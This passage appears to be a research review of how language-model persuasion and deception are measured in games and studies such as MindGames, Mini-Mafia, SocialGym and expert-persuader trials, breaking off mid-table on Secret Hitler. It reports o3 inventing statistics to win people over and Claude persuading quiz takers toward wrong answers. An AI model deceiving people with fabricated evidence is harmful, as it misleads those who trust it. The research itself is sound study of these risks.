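Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people without planning theory of mind. Their main evidence is that o3 failed the hidden games with the bot but still persuaded people in the second experiment. To investigate the difference, they also calculated what the bot would have chosen if it had been shown the facts that each speaker revealed to a human listener. In the second experiment's hidden condition, o3 persuaded 51% of listeners but would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games. In the revealed condition, the figures were 66% and 17%.

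Human speakers fared no better in the replays. They would have persuaded the bot in 2% of hidden games and none of the revealed ones, although people who actually faced the bot won 29% and 22%. A replay can't measure a speaker's ability, because speakers adapt to the listener. If a person agrees after hearing one fact, the speaker has no reason to reveal the second fact that the bot would have needed. Moore and colleagues suggest that people plan around a listener's mind only when the task forces them to.

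Ties account for much of the difference between people and the bot. In the worked example, a listener who learns only C's hidden fact sees all three proposals tied at zero. The bot stays with C, but a person may give the speaker the benefit of the doubt and choose A. The researchers told human listeners to listen to the other player and gave them no rule for ties.

In the second experiment, the listener and the simulated bot made different choices in 39% of games. In 20% of games, the two choices were equally good on the facts revealed. In the other 19%, the listener's choice was better for the listener when all the facts were counted, and the bot's choice was almost never better. Speakers' success rates were about 40 points higher with people than in the replays, so in nearly all of these disagreements the listener must have made the choice the speaker wanted. Roughly half of the extra success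 therefore came from games where the two choices were equally good on the revealed facts, and the rest came from games where the listener's choice left them better off.

Giving in to a speaker can help the listener. In the worked example, C is really worth 0 and A is worth 1, so a listener who trusts the speaker and switches from C to A gains a point without understanding why, though B would have been better still. The low replay rates therefore don't mean that o3 fooled people into bad choices, or that listeners usually found the best proposal. Listeners' bonuses averaged only 9 cents.

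People also volunteer information. A listener who asks which option is best for the environment reveals a value without being asked. This would make a hidden game much like a revealed one, where o3 is strong. Human speakers would gain less, because they were poor at choosing facts even when they could see the listener's values. Volunteered information is consistent with o3's larger improvement, but it can't explain all of its success. If o3 had chosen the right facts based on what listeners told it, those facts would have persuaded the bot as well.

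Another possibility is that o3 won people over with evidence it made up. In a game about school lunches, a listener objected that proposal A was just as good for animals and offered more choice. o3 replied that long menus lead children to throw away up to a fifth of their food, and the listener began to change their mind. In a game about ocean energy, o3 claimed its proposal would improve the health of marine life by 20%. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each attribute, so these figures have no basis in it. The bot ignores such claims, but a person has no way to check them. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often o3 made up evidence or how much it helped.

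Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding listeners with information, but their own analysis gives this little support. o3 revealed about twice as many facts as human speakers did, in messages nearly three times as long. In the second experiment, however, longer messages were associated with less success (p = 0.012), and the number of facts had no clear effect. o3 kept its advantage when the analysis controlled for both. Nearly all the long messages came from o3, so the analysis can't separate the effect of length from that of the speaker very well.

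Errors in classifying messages could make the replays look worse than they should. A human rater checked 74 of the speakers' messages and found facts in 34 of them. GPT-4o had missed 8 of those 34. If it missed a decisive fact in a conversation with a person, the simulated bot would have kept its first choice.

The experiments therefore show that o3 can persuade people without first asking what they know or want, and that its choice of facts explains only a small part of its success. This is a narrower claim than the title of the 2026 paper. It is much less certain that o3 lacks the ability to plan around a listener's mind. For someone studying Diplomacy or Werewolf, the difference between listeners matters more, because a model that persuades cooperative strangers half the time may persuade almost nobody who volunteers no information, changes plans only when the facts change, and can't be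 charmed.

### A quiz with known answers

MindGames assigns the facts, so a speaker can't win by knowing more about the world, but this also makes it hard to tell whether persuasion left people with truer beliefs. A general-knowledge quiz has known answers, and researchers can pay people for getting them right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used such a quiz to compare human persuaders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

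The researchers recruited 1,242 people. Of the 888 who took the quiz, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude. Each answered ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts of future events. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers won £10 bonuses, and human persuaders could also earn money by getting their partners to choose the assigned answer.

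Quiz takers gave the answer their persuader wanted 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a person (p < 0.001). These figures include answers they would have given anyway. The results of people who worked alone show how often that happened, so comparing accuracy with theirs is a better measure of what the messages changed.

| Persuader | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
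|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they had to defend the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when they had to defend a wrong one. Claude raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1. Claude may have done better with right answers because it knew facts that the human persuaders didn't. That explanation works less well for wrong answers, where the relevant facts would have hurt its case, though knowledge may still have helped Claude make a false answer sound plausible.

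When Liu and colleagues removed 12 questions that almost everyone answered correctly without a persuader, Claude's lead over human persuaders in truthful persuasion was no longer significant (p = 0.113). Its lead in deceptive persuasion hardly changed, with quiz takers following Claude 50.2% of the time and following human persuaders 40.5% of the time. The evidence that Claude was the better persuader is therefore strongest for deceptive persuasion.

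Claude also wrote more than the human persuaders. Liu and colleagues counted 9,027 messages from Claude, averaging 29 words, and 3,538 from people, averaging 13. That is about 750 words per quiz for Claude and 130 for a human persuader. The language analysis suggests that Claude expressed more conviction, but nobody varied conviction and length separately, so either could explain the result. The human persuaders were ordinary online participants, a weaker comparison than the expert persuaders newer models have faced.

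Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, a rate that would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders remained equally effective throughout. Quiz takers may have noticed that their partner was unreliable, because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A Diplomacy game lasts much longer and gives players more chances to catch a lie, so a persuader's results in its first few exchanges may overstate its influence over a whole game.

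In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the researchers compared the model only with people who took the quiz alone. They found that persuasiveness depended on the model. The follow-up is weaker evidence on how DeepSeek compares with human persuaders, because it included no new ones. Both studies are in a preprint.

### Comparing a speaker with the best possible one

Comparing a model with people shows who persuades more often, but not how much more persuasion was possible. In some simple games, researchers can calculate the best result any speaker could achieve. The method comes from Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The speaker announces a rule for what it will report, then learns the truth and follows the rule. The listener uses the rule to update its beliefs correctly.

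Suppose a speaker in Werewolf wants the listener to vote against Eve. Both think there is a 30% chance that Eve is a werewolf, and the listener will vote against her if that chance reaches 50%. If the speaker reveals nothing, it never gets the vote. If it promises to report Eve's role honestly, it gets the vote in 30% of games. It does best by promising to accuse Eve whenever she is a werewolf and in three-sevenths of the games in which she isn't. It then accuses her in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of games. Half of these accusations are true, so the listener has just enough reason to vote against Eve each time.

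No rule can get the vote in more than 60% of games, because the listener's beliefs must average 30% over all games and so can reach 50% in at most 30/50 of them. A model that got the vote in 45% of these games would have achieved three-quarters of the possible gain, although 45% would look mediocre without that limit.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, published at the peer-reviewed machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, turns the theory into a benchmark. One model, the speaker, argues for a claim from an existing collection of debates and persuasive texts. Another, the listener, rates its agreement with the claim on a seven-point scale before and after. The speaker's gain is the change in that rating. The benchmark also measures how much each message reveals beyond what the speaker has already said, because withholding information can be the best strategy over several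 rounds.

All the listeners in the main comparison were copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The speakers included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced larger gains. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the speaker for shifting the listener made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 perform comparably to much larger models. Its improvement carried over to other kinds of listeners, so the speaker had not just learned the quirks of one.

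These gains are harder to interpret than the 60% in the Werewolf example. That figure depends on an agreed starting probability, a known set of possible truths and a listener who reasons correctly. A debate about a controversial claim has no agreed probability, and a speaker who writes freely hasn't committed to a rule for what to say. The theory defines the largest possible gain, but the observed change in position doesn't show how close a speaker came to it.

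The listener is also less strict than the MindGames bot, because a language model can respond to a confident tone as well as to evidence. Forty-five people reviewed 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama listener, and on the whole they found that the listener changed its position in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This makes the listener more credible, but rhetoric can still produce a change that looks reasonable. Running the same speakers against a listener with fixed rules would show how much of their gain came from the information alone.

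*Verification Required*, a preprint by Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), describes MixTalk, a game in which listeners can check some claims, a defence they lacked in MindGames. The speaker describes something only it knows about, such as a used car, and mixes checkable claims with uncheckable ones. Each check counts against the listener, and a false claim counts against the speaker if a reliable check exposes it. The listener then estimates the truth.

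In tournaments between five models, those that did best as speakers often did worse as listeners. A good score in a message-only game is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge other players' claims, which is part of playing Werewolf or Diplomacy well.

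## Estimating separate skills from moves and match results

Games made up only of messages isolate persuasion, but most evidence about language models comes from logs of ordinary games. A researcher can estimate separate skills from those logs, either by scoring each move against a reference or by fitting a statistical model to the match results.

### Move loss

Move loss is the value of the best available move minus the value of the move chosen. The value is usually the probability of winning, so a move loss of 5 points means the player's chance of winning is 5 percentage points lower than it would have been with the best move.

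The result is only as accurate as the values it uses. In a solved game, the outcome of best play from every position is known, so the values are exact. In harder games, an engine (a program that plays well) can estimate them by looking ahead. In social deduction games, calculating the values requires the probability that each player holds each hidden role, which the Avalon agent GRAIL computes to choose its votes. If no calculation is practical, a researcher can compare the player's choice with an expert's.

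Suppose five players remain in Werewolf and one is a werewolf. The other votes are split, so one villager's vote will decide who is eliminated. The village wins if it eliminates the werewolf and still has a 40% chance of winning if it eliminates someone else. Voting against Dana, who has a 50% chance of being the werewolf, therefore gives the village a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% chance of winning.

| Vote against | Chance of being the werewolf | Village's chance of winning | Move loss |
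|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50% | 70% | 0 points |
| Eve | 30% | 58% | 12 points |
| Finn | 15% | 49% | 21 points |
| Gus | 5% | 43% | 27 points |

If Eve turns out to be the werewolf, a villager's vote against her wins the game but still counts as a 12-point loss, because the villager had better reasons to suspect Dana. Scoring votes by the players' true roles would reward the villager for a lucky guess.

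The probabilities should account for the chat, since listening is part of play strength. If they use only votes and deaths, a villager who rightly believes an honest Seer will seem to have made a mistake. But using the chat requires estimating how often players in each role lie.

An engine can also undervalue moves that depend on persuasion. Suppose a French attack on Belgium gives France a 40% chance of winning if England supports it and 20% if England doesn't, while holding still gives 25%. If France can reliably talk England into helping, it should attack. An engine trained on silent games might rate the attack at 20%, as if England won't help, and count the right decision as a mistake that lowers France's chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

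### Persuaded opponents leave easier positions

A player's chance of winning depends on the position as well as on the move. Suppose France's best move gives it a 30% chance of winning. If France had first persuaded Germany to send an army east, leaving Munich open, its best move would give it a 45% chance. Suppose also that in both cases France chooses a move 4 percentage points worse than the best one, so its chances are 26% in the first and 41% in the second. France plays equally well in both, so the 15-point difference comes from its earlier message to Germany.

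Measuring the loss in each position gives the right answer here, but averaging the losses over whole games can hide it again, because players tend to make bigger mistakes in harder positions. For example, two players who play identically might both lose 1 point per move when a neighbour has left a border open and 5 points when the border is contested.

| Player | Share of contested positions | Average move loss | Average with equal shares |
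|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt writer | 80% | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Persuasive writer | 40% | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |

The persuasive player seems to play better only because its neighbours leave it easier choices. Comparing the two players within each kind of position removes the difference, as does giving each kind equal weight in the average. Testing both players on the same saved positions is even more reliable, because positions of the same kind can still differ in difficulty.

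He and colleagues made a partial correction of this kind in SocialGym, their collection of 22 games, by comparing each vote with a random vote among the players still in the game. As villagers in Werewolf, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its votes against a living werewolf, compared with 39% for random votes. Qwen3-1.7B cast 16% of its votes against one, compared with 43% for random votes.

Comparing accuracy with random voting doesn't account for how much evidence the voter has. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 73% on the first day to 86% on the second, after more inspections and votes. The same model also played every seat on a team, so good reports from its Seer made its other players' votes easier. The 77% therefore measures how well a team of GPT-5-mini players shared and used information, not just one villager's judgement.

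### Comparing models with expert Werewolf players

Song and colleagues used expert choices as their reference in *Beyond Survival*. They collected more than 100 hours of Panda Kill, a televised Werewolf show, covering over 80 games and 48 players. They treated the most valuable player on the winning side as the expert at decisive moments, and gave the models only the information that was public at each of those moments.

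In the speech test, a model picks the expert's approach from nine options. The questions cover five abilities: inferring roles, judging strategy, reasoning about deception, choosing persuasive statements and weighing alternatives. The decision test compares the model's vote with the expert's, and the model's list of suspected opponents with the true roles. The table shows five of the 15 models.

| Model | Speech | Same vote as the expert | Opponents identified |
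|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4% | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 60.3% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.2% | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 48.5% | 50.7% |

The tests rank the models differently, which a single score would have hidden. DeepSeek-R1 came second in speech but twelfth at identifying opponents. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the expert's vote most often, although three other models in the table scored higher in speech.

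However, the speech score is a poor measure of persuasion. Only one of the five abilities concerns persuasive statements, and several of the others are closer to skill at playing the game. In one question about strategy, the best answer for a werewolf is to hint that a partner should reveal itself and end the day, and to name two powerful opponents as targets. Choosing that plan takes good judgement, however the werewolf words it. Picking a strong statement from a list is also easier than writing one, and nobody tested whether the chosen statements would have changed a listener's vote.

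Gemini 2.5 Pro led the speech test by more than 10 points, but it may have had an advantage because Song and colleagues used it to generate the questions and wrong answers, which human annotators then checked. They also call GPT-5-nano's 31.7% close to random, but guessing among nine options would score about 11%.

Checking whether a model's vote matches an expert's is a cruder measure than move loss. If the expert's vote gives a 70% chance of winning and the model's gives 69%, the model gets no credit, just as it would for a disastrous vote. Experts also sometimes vote deceptively, for example against a teammate to seem honest, and copying such a vote makes sense only as part of the same plan.

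Other players' persuasion can affect a measure of a model's play. In a 2025 preprint, the decision scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose by about 7% in relative terms when neutral summaries replaced the speeches, while their speech scores fell by about 5%. Both models apparently voted better when they didn't have to read the other players' commands and appeals.

### Games with little or no talk

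Playing skill can be measured more directly in games where messages can't persuade anyone. In a guessing game with honest yes-or-no answers, a researcher can calculate the value of every question. Suppose 64 candidates remain. A question whose answer is yes for half of them leaves 32 either way. A question whose answer is yes for only 8 leaves 8 one time in eight and 56 the rest of the time. That averages 50, a loss of 18 candidates compared with the even split.

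In Guess vs. AI, GPT-4o won 63.5% of 85 games (95% interval about 53% to 73%) and needed 9 questions against 17. Needing fewer questions suggests better play, but the count alone can't show whether a player asked better questions or made an early guess that happened to be right. Calculating the loss for each question would distinguish the two.

Colonel Blotto is played without talking. Two players secretly divide the same number of soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. In tournaments between people and models, a researcher can score every entry against all the others. Suppose each player has 12 soldiers and three battlefields, and needs two battlefields to win. Half the entrants play 4-4-4, 30% play 6-6-0 and 20% play 5-5-2. A draw counts as half a win.

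| Entry | Score against this field | Move loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7-0-5 | 100% | 0 points |
| 6-6-0 | 85% | 15 points |
| 5-5-2 | 60% | 40 points |
| 4-4-4 | 25% | 75 points |

These losses hold only against this set of entries. If everyone switched to 7-0-5, an entry of 0-6-6 would beat them all. A model that does well in such a tournament has predicted its opponents well, which is a kind of playing strength that Diplomacy also rewards. The result would not measure how well the model could talk an opponent into a bad division of soldiers.

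### Mini-Mafia and its three ratings

If the game is simple enough, researchers can also estimate skills from results alone. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The program fixes the night actions, though the models don't know this. The mafioso kills a randomly chosen villager, and the detective investigates the mafioso and learns its role. The three survivors each send two short public messages and then vote at the same time. The town wins if the vote eliminates the mafioso, with ties broken at random.

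Fixing the night means the players no longer choose whom to kill or investigate, so little remains except discussion and one vote each. The mafioso and detective normally vote against each other, so the villager decides the outcome. The detective, who knows the truth, has to convince the villager of it, and the mafioso has to make the villager doubt it.

Costa and Vicente give each model a rating for each role: *m* for deceiving as the mafioso, *d* for disclosing as the detective and *v* for detecting as the villager. If *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins, then

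logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

They assume that the result depends only on *v* and the difference *m* − *d*, and that the villager votes at random if the other two are equally skilled or if *v* is zero. The logit must then be zero in those cases, which rules out any term containing *v* alone or *m* − *d* alone. The simplest remaining term is the product *v*(*m* − *d*).

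Suppose *m* is 0.5, *d* is 1.5 and *v* is 1 (invented figures). The logit is 1 × (0.5 − 1.5) = −1, so the mafioso wins with probability 1 / (1 + *e*) = 27%. The next table varies the villager's value *v* and also swaps the values of *m* and *d*.

| Villager's *v* | Mafioso's win rate when *m* − *d* = −1 | Mafioso's win rate when *m* − *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |

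A villager with a high *v* does well when the detective is the more convincing speaker and badly when the mafioso is. The "detection" rating therefore measures how strongly the villager follows the more convincing side. No value of *v* describes a villager who could find the truth regardless of how well each side argued, and who would therefore win in both cases.

### What the Mini-Mafia results show

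Costa and Vicente tested ten models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.1. They ran 14,000 games, 100 for each of 140 combinations. Their published counts give each model's win rate in each role over 500 games, against the same five sets of opponents. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as villager | Wins as detective |
|---|---|---|---|
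| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.2% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.6% | 54.4% | 70.8% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35.4% | 83.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32.6% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 57.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.6% | 55.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 56.0% | 22.6% |

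Grok 3 Mini was clearly the best villager. Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, voting for the mafioso only 50.6% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. GPT-5 Mini ranked first as a detective, but its lead could easily be due to chance. In the first version of *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, which used a simpler scoring method, GPT-5 Mini's disclosure score was 2.07 ± 0.26, compared with 1.92 ± 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1.90 ± 0.24 for Grok 3 Mini.

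The formula predicts new combinations fairly well. Costa and Vicente fitted it to four-fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest, typically missing by 8.5 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.0073). Even a perfect formula would miss by about 4.5 points because of chance variation in 100 games.

They report that this error is 76.6% lower than the error from always predicting 50%, which they give as 0.0312. Their published counts imply that always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.052, and that 0.031 is the error from always predicting the average win rate. The formula therefore beat a harder baseline than they claim. But all the tested combinations had the same model in at least two roles, so the fit is weaker evidence about games between three different models.

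The formula also predicts one result badly. It implies that changing the opponents should multiply every villager's logit by the same factor. With GPT-5 Mini as both mafioso and detective, Grok 3 Mini's side won 98% of games and Claude Opus 4.1's won 93%. With Mistral 7B in both roles, Grok's side won 70%, so Opus's side should have won about 64%, but it won 43%. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap, although one large miss among 50 results is weaker evidence against the formula than it would be if this were the only result tested.

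Clumsy writing may be part of the reason. In one game, Mistral, playing a detective called Charlie, referred to "Charlie and myself" as if they were two people. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, took this as a sign of guilt and voted against Charlie. A villager that reads closely may vote against a weak writer because of errors that have nothing to do with lying, and a single rating that applies against every opponent can't represent this effect.

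The rankings also depend on the prompt. Costa and Vicente cut the instructions from about 800 words to 12 and retested the models as mafiosi. The new scores correlated with the original ones at only 0.5 ± 0.2. Their paper is a preprint, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Separate ratings for hidden and ordinary roles

Elo ratings use a simpler version of the same idea, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If every villager had the same *v*, the Mini-Mafia formula would be an Elo system for mafiosi and detectives. An Elo system can also separate roles by giving each model one rating per side, as He and colleagues did for SocialGym's six hidden-role games. One rating covers the minority with something to hide, such as werewolves or spies, and the other covers the majority who try to find them.

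Across all models and hidden-role games, a model's ratings on the two sides differed by more than 100 points in 37 of 60 cases. In The Resistance, a game similar to Avalon, GPT-5-mini was rated 1296 on the ordinary side and 1076 as a Spy. A player rated 220 points above its opponent has an expected win rate of 78%. Qwen2.5-3B was rated higher as a Spy, at 1050, than on the ordinary side, at 603.

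Some of the gap between a model's ratings in different roles comes from the game's rules. In Chameleon, every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word. Everyone gives a clue to the word, and the others try to identify the Chameleon, who tries to blend in. When all players moved at random, the Chameleon had a 200-point Elo advantage. All ten models had higher ratings as the Chameleon, but on average only 138 points of the gap remained after He and colleagues subtracted the random-play advantage. Without that subtraction, a reader might conclude that language models are much better at hiding than at identifying the Chameleon.

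Without discussion, the gap between the best and worst models' ratings in Werewolf shrank from 725 points to 232. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of their games with discussion and 30% without it. Yet the models stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The models that gained most from discussion were mostly those that already did better without it, so we can't tell from these ratings whether they were more persuasive or had better information to share.

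### What a deception rating contains

A rating for the mafioso or the werewolves is based on wins, but a deceiver can win or lose for reasons unrelated to deception, such as its own vote. In one Mini-Mafia game, a mafioso run by Mistral described a dream about a red rose when the detective accused it. The villager distrusted the detective and voted against the detective, so the deception had worked. But the mafioso voted against the villager instead of the detective. All three players received one vote, and the random tie-break eliminated the mafioso.

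Move loss measures how much that mistake reduced the mafioso's chance of winning. Given the other two votes, the mafioso would have been certain to win by voting against the detective. Voting against the villager gave it a two-thirds chance, a loss of 33 percentage points. The result counts as a failure of deception in the Mini-Mafia ratings, even though the mafioso had persuaded the villager, the only player it needed to persuade.

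Opponents' mistakes can have the opposite effect. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 was the villager and GPT-5 Mini played the other two roles. The detective announced her finding, and Sonnet wrote in its last message that it was leaning towards believing her. It then voted against her, and the mafioso won. The formula credits that win to the mafioso's deception, though Sonnet's last message suggests it had mostly seen through the lie.

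Speaking last also helps: mafiosi won 41.5% of the games in which they did so, compared with 35.4% overall, and detectives gained about 7 points. The speaking order is random, so this advantage evens out over many games. Players choose when to reveal their roles, however, so differences in that timing remain. As detective, GPT-5 Mini announced its finding in the first round in 99.8% of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role at any point in 69.9% of its games.

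Llama's detectives won only 22.6% of their games. If a detective says nothing and votes for the mafioso, and the villager votes at random for one of the other two players, the town wins at least half the time. Llama did worse than that, so either the villagers turned against it or it often voted for the wrong player. The win counts can't distinguish between these explanations, so its low "disclosure" rating may reflect bad decisions as much as unconvincing messages.

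SocialGym shows how much a result can depend on the opponents. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of their games against other models but 37% when GPT-5-mini also played the villagers. An Elo rating adjusts for the strength of the opponents, but not for the kind of mistake they make. In Chameleon, GPT-4o's players named the secret word aloud in 96% of their games as ordinary players, and GPT-5-mini's did so in 70%. A caught Chameleon guessed the word correctly 63% of the time when a player had named it, compared with 15% when nobody had. Those correct guesses raise the Chameleon's rating even though they require no skill at deceiving.

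A detection rating can be just as misleading. In Insider, players ask questions to find a secret word, then try to identify the one player who already knew it. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, ranked first in this game. Its ordinary players asked such poor questions that the Insider usually had to be the one to say the word, and they caught the Insider in 76% of the games in which somebody found the word. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, which made the Insider harder to identify, and they caught it in only 26%.

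Scoring what listeners did measures persuasion more directly than scoring who won. In Mini-Mafia, counting the villager's votes against the detective would remove the effects of the mafioso's own vote and the tie-break. He et al. took a similar approach in their two alliance games, Survivor and Dead Last. After a player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with 24% by chance. After GPT-5-mini's first call against a player, the figure was 74%. But there was no record of the others' planned votes, so GPT-5-mini may have named players they were already likely to vote against.

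## Comparing models with people on equal terms

Tournaments between language models show which model does best against the others, but not whether any of them persuades better than a person would. Answering that question requires human players, and a fair comparison is hard to arrange because models and people differ in much more than skill.

### What has to match

Suppose a model and a person each take over the same accuser in 200 saved Werewolf games. The village votes as the accuser wants in 60% of the model's games and 45% of the person's (invented figures). Both start from the same positions, so earlier play can't explain the 15-point gap, but several other factors could.

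The person may be a beginner paid a flat fee, with little reason to try hard. The model may write 300 words in the time the person takes to type 50. It can reread the whole transcript before each message, and its training data may include strategy guides that the person has never seen. Experimenters can remove most of these differences by recruiting experienced players, paying them for results, and giving both sides the same notes and the same limits on length and speed.

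Listeners may also react to who they think is speaking, as Cicero's opponents may have done. Withholding the speaker's identity doesn't prevent this, because people guess. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), 142 people played a game in which partners develop shared ways of describing things. Of those with a human partner, 84% believed the partner was human. Of those with a model as a partner, 12% believed it was human when it had its default instructions, and 59% did when it was instructed to write like a person. Those instructions also made its messages about as short as people's, so message length may affect who listeners think is speaking.

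What listeners know about AI also affects how easily they are persuaded. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than a control group (p = 0.045). If the control group was persuaded 50% of the time, the role-players would be persuaded about 37% of the time. Assigning listeners to speakers at random keeps one speaker from getting a more sceptical audience.

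### Expert persuaders against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, matched many of these conditions. Their preprint reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 listeners. The experiments did not involve games, so the speakers had no moves to choose.

In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The AI speakers were frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers didn't tell listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

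| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
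| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours of preparation, 7 of practice | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary workers could also win prizes of up to £1,000. A study using only ordinary workers would have found a lead nearly twice as large as the one over the debaters, who included four world champions.

Before the second experiment, the coached debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The table shows the AI leading them by 4.1 points in the second experiment, down from 6.0 points in the equivalent comparison in the first.

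The second experiment also held some of the AI models to human speed and length. In the first, debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The researchers delayed the capped AI's replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit each day to

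(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*),

where *E* is the desired average, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next limit would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

The capped AI tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The uncapped AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the capped one. The cap therefore accounts for essentially all of the AI's lead over the coached debaters, although these results don't show whether length or speed mattered more. The cap also raised listeners' ratings of how human the AI seemed by 7.5 points, so the comparison was not perfectly matched.

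In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised giving by 21.3 pence per listener and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. This experiment had no capped AI, so the cause of Claude's larger effect is less clear.

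Most of the change in opinion faded. When the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

### Whether supplying more facts is persuasive skill

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it supplied. The cap cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of AI and human speakers, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart.

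The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about 4.6 per conversation and still tied with the capped AI, which made 12. On the study's logarithmic scale, the drop from 37 claims to 12 is slightly larger than the drop from 12 to 4.6. If the AI lost 4.2 points from the first drop, the second should have left the debaters about 3.6 points behind the capped AI. They tied instead, so they seem to have gained more from each claim, perhaps by choosing claims that suited the listener.

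Whether volume counts as skill depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the goal is to predict who will win an ordinary online conversation, volume should count, because the AI will have the same advantage there. If the goal is to judge how well a speaker argues, it is better to treat volume as a separate advantage, since several human writers working together could supply some of it. But volume takes more than fast typing, because finding 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes also requires knowledge.

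In Diplomacy, a player who needs 95 seconds per message can send nine messages in a 15-minute talking phase, split among six rivals. A model could send all six a detailed proposal in the first minute. Werewolf games that limit everyone to one short message per turn remove most of this speed advantage. Running a game with and without such a limit shows how much of a model's lead comes from writing faster.

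### Impact scores in Secret Hitler

Comparisons in social deduction games have matched far fewer of the conditions under which models and people play. Bauer compared models' games of five-player Secret Hitler with about 1,000 games between experienced people, most of which had seven players. The models faced four reputation-based programs, while the people faced one another.

One of Bauer's measures, the impact score, estimates how much a player's actions help their own side. A formula rates each position from −1 (best for the fascist side) to 1 (best for the Liberals), based on the policies enacted, the remaining cards, the president's powers, the danger of Hitler's election and how well the Liberals have identified the roles. The impact score is the average change in this rating over the rounds in which the player helps to govern, with the sign reversed for the Fascist and Hitler. For example,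 if a Fascist chancellor's choice moves the rating from 0.10 to −0.05, the Fascist scores +0.15 for that round.

| Model | Impact as Liberal | Impact as Fascist | Impact as Hitler | Win rate as Hitler |
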